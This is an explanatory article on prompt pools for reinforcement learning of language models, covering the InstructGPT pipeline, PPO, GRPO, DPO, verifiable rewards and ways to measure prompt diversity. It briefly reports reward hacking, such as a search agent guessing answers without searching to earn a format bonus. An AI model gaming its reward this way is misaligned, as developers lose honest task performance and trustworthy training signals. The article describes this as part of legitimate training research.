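# Prompt pools for reinforcement learning of language models: diversity, answer quality and sources

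## What is a prompt pool, and where does it enter training?

A prompt pool is the set of inputs used to train a language model with reinforcement learning. Each prompt is a text for the model to respond to, such as a question, an instruction, a programming problem or the earlier turns of a conversation. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and produces a response by picking one token after another. During reinforcement learning, the model responds to prompts from the pool, a scoring program gives each response a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more probable. Because nobody has to write answers beforehand, a prompt pool may contain only prompts, whereas the datasets of earlier training stages consist largely of text for the model to imitate.

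Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on written answers, and in many cases train a second model to score responses, before using the prompt pool for reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which takes a statistical perspective, still describes the last three steps as the typical pipeline and traces them to InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project. InstructGPT is old and its datasets are small by present standards, but it remains a convenient example because OpenAI published the size and make-up of each dataset.

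### One request in three datasets

Pretraining needs no prompts, because the model learns from stretches of text by predicting each token from the ones before it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, pretrained the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on more than 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage, but a pretrained model that receives a request may continue the text instead of answering, for instance by adding more requests of the same kind.

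Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made InstructGPT by training GPT-3, a pretrained model from 2020, to follow instructions, with the help of about 40 contractors. Their paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, includes a made-up example of what their customers typed, a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. Suppose this request had entered all three of their datasets.

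Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate written answers. In this case, a contractor writes the requested story. Each training record contains the request and the story, and training raises the probability of the contractor's words given the request. If the contractor writes a dull story, the model learns to write dull stories.

To produce data for the reward model, existing versions of the language model write between four and nine stories for a request, and a contractor only ranks them. The record consists of the request and its ranked responses. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, meaning two responses to one prompt with a label for the better one, so four stories give six pairs and nine give 36. Ouyang and colleagues used these pairs to train the reward model, a language model modified to output a single score instead of a next token. Training adjusts the scores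 until the gap between two of them matches the probability that a contractor prefers one response to the other. A gap of zero means a 50% chance, and a gap of one point means a 73% chance that the contractor prefers the higher-scoring response. The record holds only the order of the stories, so it doesn't show whether any of them are good. From many thousands of pairs, the reward model should learn a scoring rule that also works on stories and requests outside its training data.

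In the reinforcement learning stage, each record contains only the request. The model writes a story, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm uses the score to update the model. The story is then no longer needed, and when the same request comes up again, the model writes a new one. Ouyang and colleagues ran 256,000 such rounds over about 31,000 distinct prompts, or roughly eight per prompt.

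| InstructGPT training stage | One record | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompt with a written answer | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Reward model | Prompt with 4 to 9 ranked responses | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompt alone | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

The fine-tuning total somewhat overstates how many distinct instructions that dataset contains, because the researchers made several records from one contractor's instruction by attaching different worked examples to it.

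The last stage, shown in the bottom row, used a prompt pool with no human labels, but it depended on rankings and many written answers that contractors had produced for the earlier stages. The reward model was trained on the rankings. Training started from the model fine-tuned on the written answers, and the researchers shifted the reward scale so that those answers scored zero on average. In the version usually called InstructGPT, they also mixed in ordinary pretraining text, eight examples for every response the model produced, because without it the model did worse on standard language tests.

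### The terms of the reinforcement learning stage

Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A rollout is one response that the policy samples during training. When the model works as an agent, using tools such as a search engine or a command line, a rollout is the whole sequence of actions, and the "prompt" is a task and the software environment where the model must carry it out. The chip maker NVIDIA built one such environment for the models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), with tasks that require searching US company filings, reading them and submitting an answer with its sources. For agentic tasks in terminals, software repositories and web search, NVIDIA let a single rollout run for up to two hours.

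Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Alongside the policy, PPO trains a network to predict the score of each response. It then makes a response more probable if it scores above the prediction and less probable if it scores below. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy. At the setting used for InstructGPT, it gives no further credit once a token's probability has changed by more than a fifth from what it was when the policy sampled it.

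Most recent recipes use some form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the predicting network and compares rollouts with one another. The policy responds to the same prompt many times (16 in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). If four of the 16 responses are correct and score 1 while the other twelve score 0, the group average is 0.25. Each correct response is then 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it. The usual version of GRPO divides these differences by the spread of scores in the group, and the update shifts the policy towards the above-average responses. The share of correct responses, here 25%, is the policy's pass rate on that prompt. At a pass rate of 0% or 100%, all responses have the same score, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

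A KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy's response probabilities move away from those of its starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token to keep the policy from over-optimizing the reward model, whose scores only estimate what people prefer. A policy optimized hard enough against such scores will find responses that score well for the wrong reasons, which is known as reward hacking. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Rufus-Air*, an openly documented training recipe from Amazon. While training a search agent, they added a bonus for putting the final answer in the required format, but removed it because the policy learned to earn it by guessing without searching.

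The KL penalty is now optional. Chang and colleagues set it to zero when training on reasoning problems, but kept a small penalty for the search agent because the policy's choices had grown steadily more random without it.

### Where current recipes use checkers and where they use judges

InstructGPT's only source of reward was a learned model of contractors' preferences. Current recipes rely heavily on verifiable rewards, which a program computes by a check such as a unit test or a match with a known answer. Each record must therefore include what the check needs as well as the prompt. The reasoning pool for Rufus-Air holds 121,161 prompts, and most are checked against a reference answer, a known correct answer with a median length of five tokens. The reference answer lets the checker tell right from wrong but doesn't show the reasoning, which the policy has to find. The coding pool holds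 29,405 problems with tests, and a program earns a reward of 1 if it passes all the tests selected for that problem and 0 otherwise.

Some developers now train no reward model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program can unambiguously check the answer to every prompt in the pool, so training does not need a separate reward model, whose noise could dominate the training signal. NVIDIA's smaller model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, likewise went through only supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reports that developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference training. It argues that where a program can verify correctness, adding a learned judge mainly gives the model something to exploit.

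There is no unit test for the story of the bear and the seal, so recipes for general assistants still include a learned judge, though they use it at different points in training. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA trained with verifiable rewards first, then ran a separate stage for software engineering, and ended with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains against a model of human preferences. Six months later, for Nemotron 3.5 Super, it used checkers and reward models together in a single stage and sent each sample to whichever suited it. Chang and colleagues placed RLHF last of eight stages because they reasoned that a model should train for as little time as possible against a reward it can game. They chose this order from experience and did not compare it with alternatives in a controlled test.

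For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* replaces the single-number reward model with a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in text before it gives a score, guided by a rubric (a list of explicit criteria). *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the general approach, in which a language model acts as a judge, assessing each criterion, and the results are combined into one reward. According to the paper, this extends reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks but makes it depend strongly on the quality of the judge. DeepSeek uses the policy itself as the judge and trains it in both roles with only a small set of human annotations.

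Two related methods use similar data differently. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. It uses stored responses, so the policy does not have to generate new ones. On-policy distillation needs only prompts, so a good prompt pool is useful even when the last stage of training involves no reward. The student model responds to a prompt, and a stronger or more specialized teacher model provides its probabilities for each token as the training signal instead of a reward. DeepSeek merged more than ten specialist models into one this way, and NVIDIA used the method to combine the specialists behind Nemotron 3.5 Super, with prompts from the environments in which it had trained them.

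Written answers have become more plentiful since InstructGPT, which had fewer prompts for fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning set for Rufus-Air contains 9.01 million samples, while its largest pool for reinforcement learning has about 121,000 prompts. The fine-tuning samples come from public datasets, several of which include responses by other language models.

### The claim about prompts and answers

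A common claim is that diverse prompts matter more than good answers. Prompt diversity is how widely the prompts in a pool vary in topic, task, wording, difficulty and context. Studies measure it differently, so a pool that counts as diverse in one study may not in another.

The final stage of Rufus-Air shows why the claim is appealing. Chang and colleagues filtered a public preference dataset to 75,815 records and trained on the prompts alone, without the stored responses or human labels. The preferred responses in that dataset average only 79 tokens, against 1,055 in another dataset they considered, but their brevity could not harm the policy because it never saw them. During this stage, the model's win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, which uses open-ended prompts, rose from 39% to 53%. The same recipe also provides evidence against the claim. Chang and colleagues list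 diverse, high-quality fine-tuning data among their main findings and say it sets a minimum level of capability that all later stages build on, though they do not separate the effect of diversity from that of quality.

Part of the disagreement arises because "answer" has more than one meaning. In supervised fine-tuning, an answer is a demonstration that the model learns to copy, including its faults. In preference data, the answers are candidates for ranking, and their quality is separate from the quality of the ranking. A contractor can, for example, carefully rank a set of bad stories. Even careful contractors sometimes disagree; those who labelled the training data for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

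With a verifiable reward, "answer" usually means the reference answer. The policy never imitates it, but an error in it rewards wrong responses and penalizes right ones. NVIDIA used a reference more broadly when it trained a specialist model for chat. A generative reward model compared each of the policy's responses with a fixed response from Gemma 4, another developer's model. The fixed response served as the standard the policy had to beat, rather than as a demonstration or an answer key.

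Finally, an answer can be a rollout, which the policy generates itself instead of receiving it with the prompt. Its quality depends on what earlier training has made the policy able to produce. *What Broke & Why* states that reinforcement learning reshapes attempts a model already makes and cannot reinforce an attempt it never makes. If every rollout on a prompt fails, a more varied pool cannot replace a demonstration that the policy could have learned from.

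## Why can reinforcement learning use prompts without answers, and why many of them?

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both adjust the policy, which gives each response y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x). They differ in what they maximize. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, write the two objectives one after the other. With the usual KL penalty added, they are:

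- Supervised fine-tuning maximizes the sum of log π(y | x) over all pairs (x, y) in the dataset.
- Reinforcement learning maximizes the average of r(x, y) − β log (π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), where x comes from the prompt pool and y comes from the policy itself.

Here r(x, y) is the response's score, π₀ is the model at the start of this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty (Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02 for InstructGPT). The average of the logarithm over the policy's responses is the KL divergence.

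In supervised fine-tuning, the response y comes from the dataset, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy generates it. The dataset therefore only has to contain the prompt x and anything needed to compute the reward r.

### One update, step by step

Reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward over responses that the model samples, even though changing the model's parameters also changes which responses come up. For a single prompt x, the expected reward is the sum of π(y | x) r(x, y) over all possible responses y. The score r(x, y) of a given response does not depend on the model's parameters, so the gradient (the direction in which the expected reward rises fastest) is the sum of r(x, y) ∇π(y | x). Since ∇π equals π ∇log π, this is the same as the sum of π(y | x) r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x), which is an average over the model's own responses. The training algorithm can therefore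 estimate the gradient by sampling some responses, multiplying each score by ∇log π(y | x) and averaging the results. This requires only the scores, not knowledge of how the scorer works, so a unit test serves as well as a neural network.

Supervised fine-tuning would use the same term, ∇log π(y | x), as its gradient if y were the written answer. A reinforcement learning update therefore amounts to fine-tuning on the policy's own responses, where each response has a weight that depends on its score and can be negative.

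Raw scores make poor weights because, if all of them are positive, the update pushes up every sampled response, good or bad, and the differences emerge only over many samples. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, a number that may depend on the prompt but not on the response. This leaves the average gradient unchanged because the probabilities of all responses always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, even when multiplied by a constant. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, explain that under suitable conditions the baseline that gives the least noisy gradient is the expected reward on that prompt. PPO estimates this reward with a separate network, and GRPO uses the average score of the group of responses sampled for the prompt.

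Suppose a batch includes the request for a story about a bear and a seal. The policy writes four stories, and the reward model scores them 1.2, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.5.

| Story | Score | Minus the mean of all four | Minus the mean of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.13 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.07 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.27 |

Researchers call these differences advantages. The update makes stories 1 and 4 more probable and stories 2 and 3 less probable, in proportion to their advantages. Story 2 loses probability despite its positive score because the policy can already do better on this prompt. In GRPO, every token of a response receives the same advantage, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes. A clumsy sentence in story 1 therefore becomes more probable too, and only more samples can distinguish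 the good parts of the story from the bad.

The last column shows a variant that leaves each story's own score out of its baseline. Including that score makes the baseline depend slightly on the response, and Gong and colleagues show that this multiplies the average gradient by (G − 1)/G for a group of G responses. With four stories, the factor is three quarters, which works like a slightly lower learning rate.

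One way to apply the KL penalty is to subtract it from the scores. If story 1 were 20 times as probable under the current policy as under the starting model, a β of 0.02 would lower its score of 1.2 by 0.06.

Adding 10 to all four scores would change none of the advantages. This suits reward models because they learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, which don't determine the overall level of the scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that two reward functions imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy if their difference depends only on the prompt. A reward model therefore does harm here if it ranks the bear stories in the wrong order, but not if it scores them all too low by the same amount.

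### Where the supervision comes from

Human judgement enters the objective through the reward r. When r is a reward model, the supervision comes from the labels on its training pairs. *COPR* (2023), a paper on learning human preferences in successive stages, notes that standard RLHF can use additional unlabelled prompts because the reward model scores whatever the policy generates. The quality of those scores depends on how well the reward model generalizes, which tends to be worse on unfamiliar prompts.

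When r is a checker, the supervision comes from the check. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) describes a common arrangement for mathematics problems, in which a program looks for an answer in the last 300 characters of the response and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. Each prompt must therefore be stored with its known answer, though still without a worked solution.

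A program can check some responses using only the prompt. If the user asks for two paragraphs, it can count them. It can also solve the problems that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, which chain additions and multiplications in a number system with scrambled symbols.

Their experiment also shows how much reinforcement learning can depend on supervision the starting policy has already received. They fine-tuned three versions of a small model on 2,048 problems with written solutions. The solutions worked forwards from the input for the first version, backwards from the result for the second, and a mix of the two for the third. All three models solved about 80% of short problems. The researchers then trained each on 1,024 harder problems by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. Accuracy on the harder problems levelled off at about 60% for the forwards model and 50% for the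 backwards model, while the mixed model reached at least 95% because it learned which method suited which problem.

The reinforcement learning prompts were of the same kind in each case, so the difference came from the written solutions in the earlier stage. The reinforcement learning objective averages over responses that the policy samples, and a policy that has seen only one method will rarely sample the other. This result comes from one small model on one artificial task, but it fits the mathematics closely.

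### What a large pool adds

A large pool is easier to build when its prompts need no answers. One reason to want many prompts is to cover more of the kinds of requests that people will send. Developers care about those requests, but the objective averages only over the prompts in the pool. If the pool contains no requests for stories, the objective doesn't reward good stories, and any improvement in them has to carry over from other tasks.

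There is some evidence that a pool's coverage affects what the policy learns. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares policies after up to 15 passes over different mixtures of verifiable and open-ended prompts. From the fifth pass on, mathematics and coding scores were similar across the mixtures, but scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended chat, rose with the share of open-ended prompts trained under a reward model. One mixture dipped at the fifth pass before recovering. The comparison concerns the pool's make-up rather than its size. Mixtures with more open-ended prompts also got more of their reward from a learned model and less from a checker, so coverage may not explain the whole difference.

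*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) varied the prompts in an older setting, with a 13-billion-parameter model. Prompts that better matched the test improved mathematics scores when mathematics was the target, but had little or no effect on the average over all 11 benchmarks. Coverage seems to matter most when the pool would otherwise lack the kind of task being tested.

Using many prompts also makes the gradient less noisy. Each update uses a small sample of prompts and a small sample of responses to each, so its direction depends partly on chance. For B prompts with G responses each, Gong and colleagues give the expected squared error of the gradient as c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG(G − 1)). Here c₁ measures how much the ideal gradient differs from prompt to prompt, while c₂ and c₃ measure how much the estimate varies with the responses the policy samples. More prompts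 reduce all three terms, whereas more responses per prompt leave c₁/B unchanged.

Gong and colleagues also measured these quantities, and the part due to prompts was usually small. On DAPO-Math-17k, a set of mathematics problems, c₃ was 507 times c₁, and on an artificial task of converting numbers between bases it was 7 times c₁. In both cases c₂ was close to c₃. For a batch of 16 prompts with eight responses each, these ratios imply that differences between prompts cause just over 1% of the squared error on DAPO-Math-17k and nearly half on base conversion. If the total number of responses is fixed, the error is smallest with 1 + √(c₃/c₁) responses per prompt, which is about 24 for DAPO-Math-17k and between three and four for base conversion.

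The noise argument concerns the number of prompts in a batch, not the number in the pool. Gong and colleagues note that when training draws prompts without repeats, the pool size m changes the prompt term only by a factor of about 1 − B/(m − 1), where B is the number of prompts per batch. With 256 prompts per batch and a pool of 31,000, the factor is 0.992, and doubling the pool would raise it to 0.996. Once a pool is many times larger than a batch, adding prompts barely changes the noise. A small pool still has the coverage problem, because its average gradient differs from the average over all the prompts that users might send, and sampling cannot remove that error.

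Theory and measurement also disagree on how to divide a fixed sampling budget. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives an error bound that strongly favours more prompts over more responses per prompt, provided that every response takes the same amount of compute. However, a new prompt takes extra compute because the model must process its text before responding. Under the paper's refined rule, the best number of responses per prompt grows with the two-thirds power of the ratio between that extra compute and the compute for one response, so if the ratio rises eightfold, the best number of responses quadruples. The paper calls its bound conservative because it does not separate variation between prompts from variation between responses, which is what Gong and colleagues measured.

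Experiments in *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) suggest using more responses per prompt as training gets longer. With the total batch fixed at 8,192 responses, the best setting on easy problems shifted steadily from more prompts to more responses per prompt as total compute grew. On hard problems, the best setting depended strongly on the stage of training.

### How often training returns to the same prompt

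A large pool also reduces how often each prompt is repeated. A run that draws 256 prompts a step for 1,000 steps makes 256,000 draws, which is about eight passes through a pool of 31,000 prompts. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage (Ouyang and colleagues) made the same number of draws in 500 steps of 512. When the policy responds several times to each prompt, *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) gives the total number of responses as passes × prompts × responses per prompt in each pass. At 16 responses per draw, the 256,000 draws produce about 4.1 million responses, or about 132 for each prompt.

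Suppose the reward model overrates stories in which the bear learns a moral lesson. With 132 attempts at the request, the policy has many chances to produce such an ending, and each time it does, the update makes the ending more probable. If the pool had 256,000 prompts and the run drew each once, the policy would get only 16 attempts at this one. It would have fewer chances to learn faults specific to one prompt, but would still learn qualities that are rewarded on many prompts.

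The argument does not hold for reward errors that are shared across prompts. When Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge summaries, GPT-4 with a simple instruction favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. A reward with that bias errs in the same direction on every prompt, so a larger pool does not reduce the bias.

At least in mathematics, repeating prompts has done less harm in experiments than the argument suggests. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) kept the total amount of training data fixed and found no significant decline in performance when the pool was reused up to 25 times. This may be partly because the policy changes between passes and produces new responses to the same prompts. InstructGPT's reward model, by contrast, learned from stored responses and quickly overfit when trained on them for more than one pass.

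Deliberately repeating prompts can speed up early training. In *Prompt Replay*, Baroian and Berger (2026) reused prompts that the policy had answered correctly about half the time, and had the policy write new responses each time. They limited how soon and how often a prompt could be reused, to reduce overfitting. Accuracy rose faster at first, but then levelled off and ended no higher than with ordinary sampling. They attributed this to overly aggressive settings.

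Both results come from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, so they are better evidence about memorization than about the faults of a learned reward. A large pool doesn't guarantee protection from those faults either. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained on more than 200,000 prompts, and the reward kept rising long after most of their reasoning benchmarks had levelled off. Experiments have measured tolerance of repeated mathematics prompts, but the idea that more prompts limit the exploitation of a reward model is still only a plausible argument.

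### Why direct preference optimization needs labelled responses

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective, expected reward minus a KL penalty, without sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution, in which the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). Rearranging this gives the reward as β log (π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Computing that term would require summing over all possible responses, but it cancels in the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, and a preference label depends only on that difference.

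The policy can therefore take the place of the reward model. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the quantity to minimize is

−log σ(β log (π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log (π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))),

where σ turns a gap between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers y⁺. At the start of training, π equals π₀, the gap is zero and the probability is 50%. If the policy then doubles the probability of y⁺ and halves that of y⁻, with β at 0.1, the gap becomes 0.14 and the probability about 53%.

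Every term in this formula requires two specific responses and a label for the better one. A prompt that asks for a story about a bear comes with no responses or label, so DPO cannot learn from it alone. PPO can learn from it because it samples a story and scores it with the reward model.

This limitation did not hurt DPO in the original experiments. Rafailov and colleagues trained policies to summarize Reddit posts and gave PPO additional unlabelled posts that DPO could not use. They then tested both on news articles, which neither had trained on. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, against 26% for PPO. Ivison and colleagues later found a small advantage for PPO, averaging 0.7 points over five preference datasets. Both methods used the same prompts in that comparison, so the advantage cannot have come from a larger pool. It more likely came from PPO's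 fresh responses and separate reward model.

To use bare prompts with DPO, a developer must first generate responses and have them labelled. *D2PO* (2024) describes earlier work that took the labels from human annotators, a learned reward model or the policy itself. Rafailov and colleagues had left open whether labels from the policy would work, and *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* reports that they can. In its method, a model already trained with DPO responds to prompts, and the responses are ranked by the ratio of their probabilities under the trained and starting models, which is the reward in the formula above. Two further rounds of DPO on pairs ranked this way raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 8.0 points for one model and 9.4 for another. The researchers mixed in human preference data from the original round of DPO, because a policy that trains only on its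 own rankings can rely on them too heavily.

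## How is the diversity of a prompt pool measured?

Two pools of 31,000 prompts can differ greatly in coverage. One may hold 31,000 unrelated requests, while the other repeats a few hundred requests in many wordings. Researchers have proposed many measures of this difference, and each detects some kinds of variety but misses others.

| Kind of variety | A prompt that differs from the bear request in this way |
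|---|---|
| Topic | A request for a story about a submarine |
| Task type | A request to summarize an existing story about the bear |
| Wording | The same request in other words |
| Length | The same request with a page of plot notes |
| Language | The same request in Swahili |
| Difficulty | The same request, with exactly seven words in every sentence |
| Number of turns | A fourth message in a conversation, asking for a new ending |
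| Context | The same request with a search tool, or with a developer's standing instruction to write for small children |

A developer can count tokens, turns and languages directly, and can estimate difficulty from the policy's pass rate. Diversity of topic, task type and wording is harder to measure because the developer needs some way to judge how similar two texts are.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) separates any kind of diversity into three components: how many categories the data spans, how evenly it is spread over them, and how different the categories are. For example, a pool of 990 algebra problems and ten story requests has two very different categories but is spread unevenly over them. An even split between algebra and geometry problems would fix the imbalance, but the categories would be more similar.

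### Word sequences

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of n successive words or tokens. Dividing the number of distinct n-grams by the total gives a ratio r, which is 1 if nothing repeats. The ratio tends to fall as a pool grows, because common phrases recur, so it is a poor way to compare pools of different sizes. Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, therefore multiply it by a power of the number of prompts m:

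d = r × m^p

They used runs of two tokens and set p to 0.5. One of their pools of 12,000 prompts had a d of 18.86, which implies that about 17% of its two-token runs were distinct.

N-gram measures compare wording rather than meaning. "Write a story about a bear at the beach" and "Tell me a tale of a bear by the sea" share only one of their 16 distinct two-word runs, "a bear", so the pair scores as diverse even though one story could answer both. "Find the sum of the first 100 squares" and "Find the sum of the first 100 primes" share six of their eight distinct runs, so they score as similar, although a short formula gives the first sum and the second requires finding the primes.

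### Embedding distances, clusters and tags

An embedding model turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For n prompts with vectors v₁ to vₙ, the average distance is the mean of 1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

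Paraphrases add little to the average pairwise distance, but the measure can miss outright repetition. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, built datasets of 10,000 samples that contained only 100 distinct ones. These datasets scored 0.634, the same as random selections from the full source, although models trained on the repetitive datasets performed far worse. When every distinct sample appears 100 times, only about 1% of pairs are identical, so the other 99% largely determine the average.

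Another approach groups the embeddings into clusters and counts how many the pool covers. Alternatively, a language model can tag each prompt, for example with "creative writing" or "animals", and the developer counts the distinct tags. To account for how evenly prompts are spread across clusters, the developer can compute the entropy −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of prompts in cluster k. Entropy is highest when all clusters contain the same number of prompts.

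Counts of clusters or tags depend on how finely the clustering algorithm or tagging model divides the prompts. They also don't measure variety within a category, so 100 copies of one request for a bear story count the same as requests for 100 different animal stories.

### The Vendi score

*The Vendi Score* (2022) combines all the pairwise similarities without requiring categories. The calculation starts from a table K, in which the entry for prompts i and j is their similarity and every prompt has similarity 1 with itself. Dividing K by the number of prompts gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λᵢ (the sizes of its independent directions of variation) add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

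Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

For a pool of two identical prompts and a third that is entirely different, the rows of K are (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and its eigenvalues are 2, 1 and 0. Dividing the eigenvalues by three gives 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Their entropy is 0.637, and the exponential of that is 1.89.

| Three prompts | Eigenvalues after dividing by 3 | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3 |
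| Two with similarity 0.8, one distinct | 0.60, 0.33, 0.07 | 2.35 |
| Two identical, one distinct | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1.89 |
| All identical | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

The score works as an effective number of distinct prompts. In the third row it is below 2 because one request takes up two thirds of the pool. The determinant of K, a related measure, would be 0 in that row because a single duplicate pair makes it 0. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) lists this difference as an advantage of the Vendi score.

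The Vendi score is only as good as the similarities in K. In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) had a language model generate two sets of mathematics problems, one from many example problems and few personas (descriptions of imaginary people, which vary the setting), and the other from few examples and many personas. In subsets of 10,000 problems, the persona-rich set had the higher Vendi score computed from embeddings, at 24.5 against 22.0. But models fine-tuned on it scored 38.2 on unfamiliar benchmarks, against 54.8 for models fine-tuned on the other set. The persona-rich problems covered more topics but fewer ways of reasoning.

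### Gradients in place of meanings

Jung and colleagues addressed this failure with G-Vendi, which applies the Vendi formula to gradients instead of embeddings. They give a small, fixed language model a prompt x with its solution y, compute the gradient of −log P(y | x), and scale it to length 1. A random projection then reduces it to 1,024 numbers. They use gradients because a training step on one sample reduces the error on another roughly in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. A problem about a bakery and one about a fishing boat should therefore count as similar if they require the same reasoning. G-Vendi ranked the two sets correctly, giving 63.2 to the set with varied reasoning and 51.9 to the persona-rich one.

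The formula is hard to apply to reinforcement learning because it needs a solution y, which a pool of bare prompts lacks. A developer would first have to generate solutions, and the gradient would still describe imitation of those solutions rather than learning from a reward. The measure also depends on the small model. Replacing an instruction-tuned model with its pretrained version lowered the rank correlation with performance from 0.90 to 0.77.

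### Near-duplicates and pool size

Developers usually remove exact copies first. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a data preparation toolkit, computes a short fingerprint of each text and drops samples whose fingerprints match. MinHash finds pairs of texts with a high Jaccard similarity S, the fraction of their distinct n-grams that appear in both. It computes several groups of hashes for each text and compares two texts only if at least one whole group matches. With r groups of b hashes, *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) gives the probability that at least one group matches as 1 − (1 − S^b)^r. At its settings, 20 groups of 13 hashes, this probability is 3% for a similarity of 0.6, 68% for 0.8 and 99.7% for 0.9.

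MinHash misses paraphrases, so *DecomposeRL* (2026) adds a pass that compares embeddings. It keeps the first text in each group of similar texts and removes later ones whose cosine similarity to the first is at least 0.70. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold. *Big-Math* (2025), a dataset for reinforcement learning, removed problems with a similarity above 0.5, while *Fine-T2I* (2026), a collection of prompts for image generators, used 0.8 with the same embedding model. *Big-Math* tested thresholds up to 0.95 and found that even 0.95 could group dissimilar problems, probably because many problems are short.

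*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports similar false matches, with n-gram overlap flagging different problems that shared a template. The paper used a cautious rule that removed a question only if another question contained its entire text. This still removed 27.2% of the mathematics samples and 7.5% of the code samples, because public datasets often share sources.

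A pool can therefore grow without becoming more diverse. If a developer duplicates every prompt, the number of clusters and the Vendi score stay the same, and the average distance barely changes. Song and colleagues' d falls by 29%, because r halves while the square root of m rises by only 41%. Large collections can contain many near-duplicates. Removing them from 4,663 algebra problems for *UGMathBench* (2025), a test of undergraduate mathematics, left 583.

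However, removing every paraphrase may be excessive. *Beyond Pass@1* (2025) found that reformulated problems helped reinforcement learning even when their content was close to the originals. The reformulations slowed the decline in the policy's randomness and raised its chance of solving a problem at least once in several attempts.

### Which measures predict performance after training?

Most tests of diversity measures use supervised fine-tuning. Song and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 24 subsets of a preference dataset, each with between 1,500 and 36,000 prompts. They used both supervised fine-tuning and a method that learns directly from ranked responses, then scored the results with a reward model. The scores rose linearly with the diversity measure d. For the ranking method, a linear fit on d had less than a quarter of the squared error of a linear fit on the number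 of prompts.

This is weaker evidence for diversity than it seems, because d rose with pool size and the researchers chose an exponent that slows its growth. The better fit may come from the square root rather than the n-grams. They also tested a fixed pool size of 12,000 prompts, picking half the prompts for low n-gram overlap with existing ones. This raised d from 18.86 to 19.75. The reward score rose in five of six comparisons, with changes ranging from −0.4 to +0.9 points.

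Two larger studies held dataset size fixed. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on 53 datasets of 10,000 samples and Qwen-2.5-7B on 25, then tested the models on chat benchmarks. Jung and colleagues fine-tuned more than 300 models and tested them on benchmarks unlike the training data. The last column below shows their results for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on sets of 100,000 mathematics problems.

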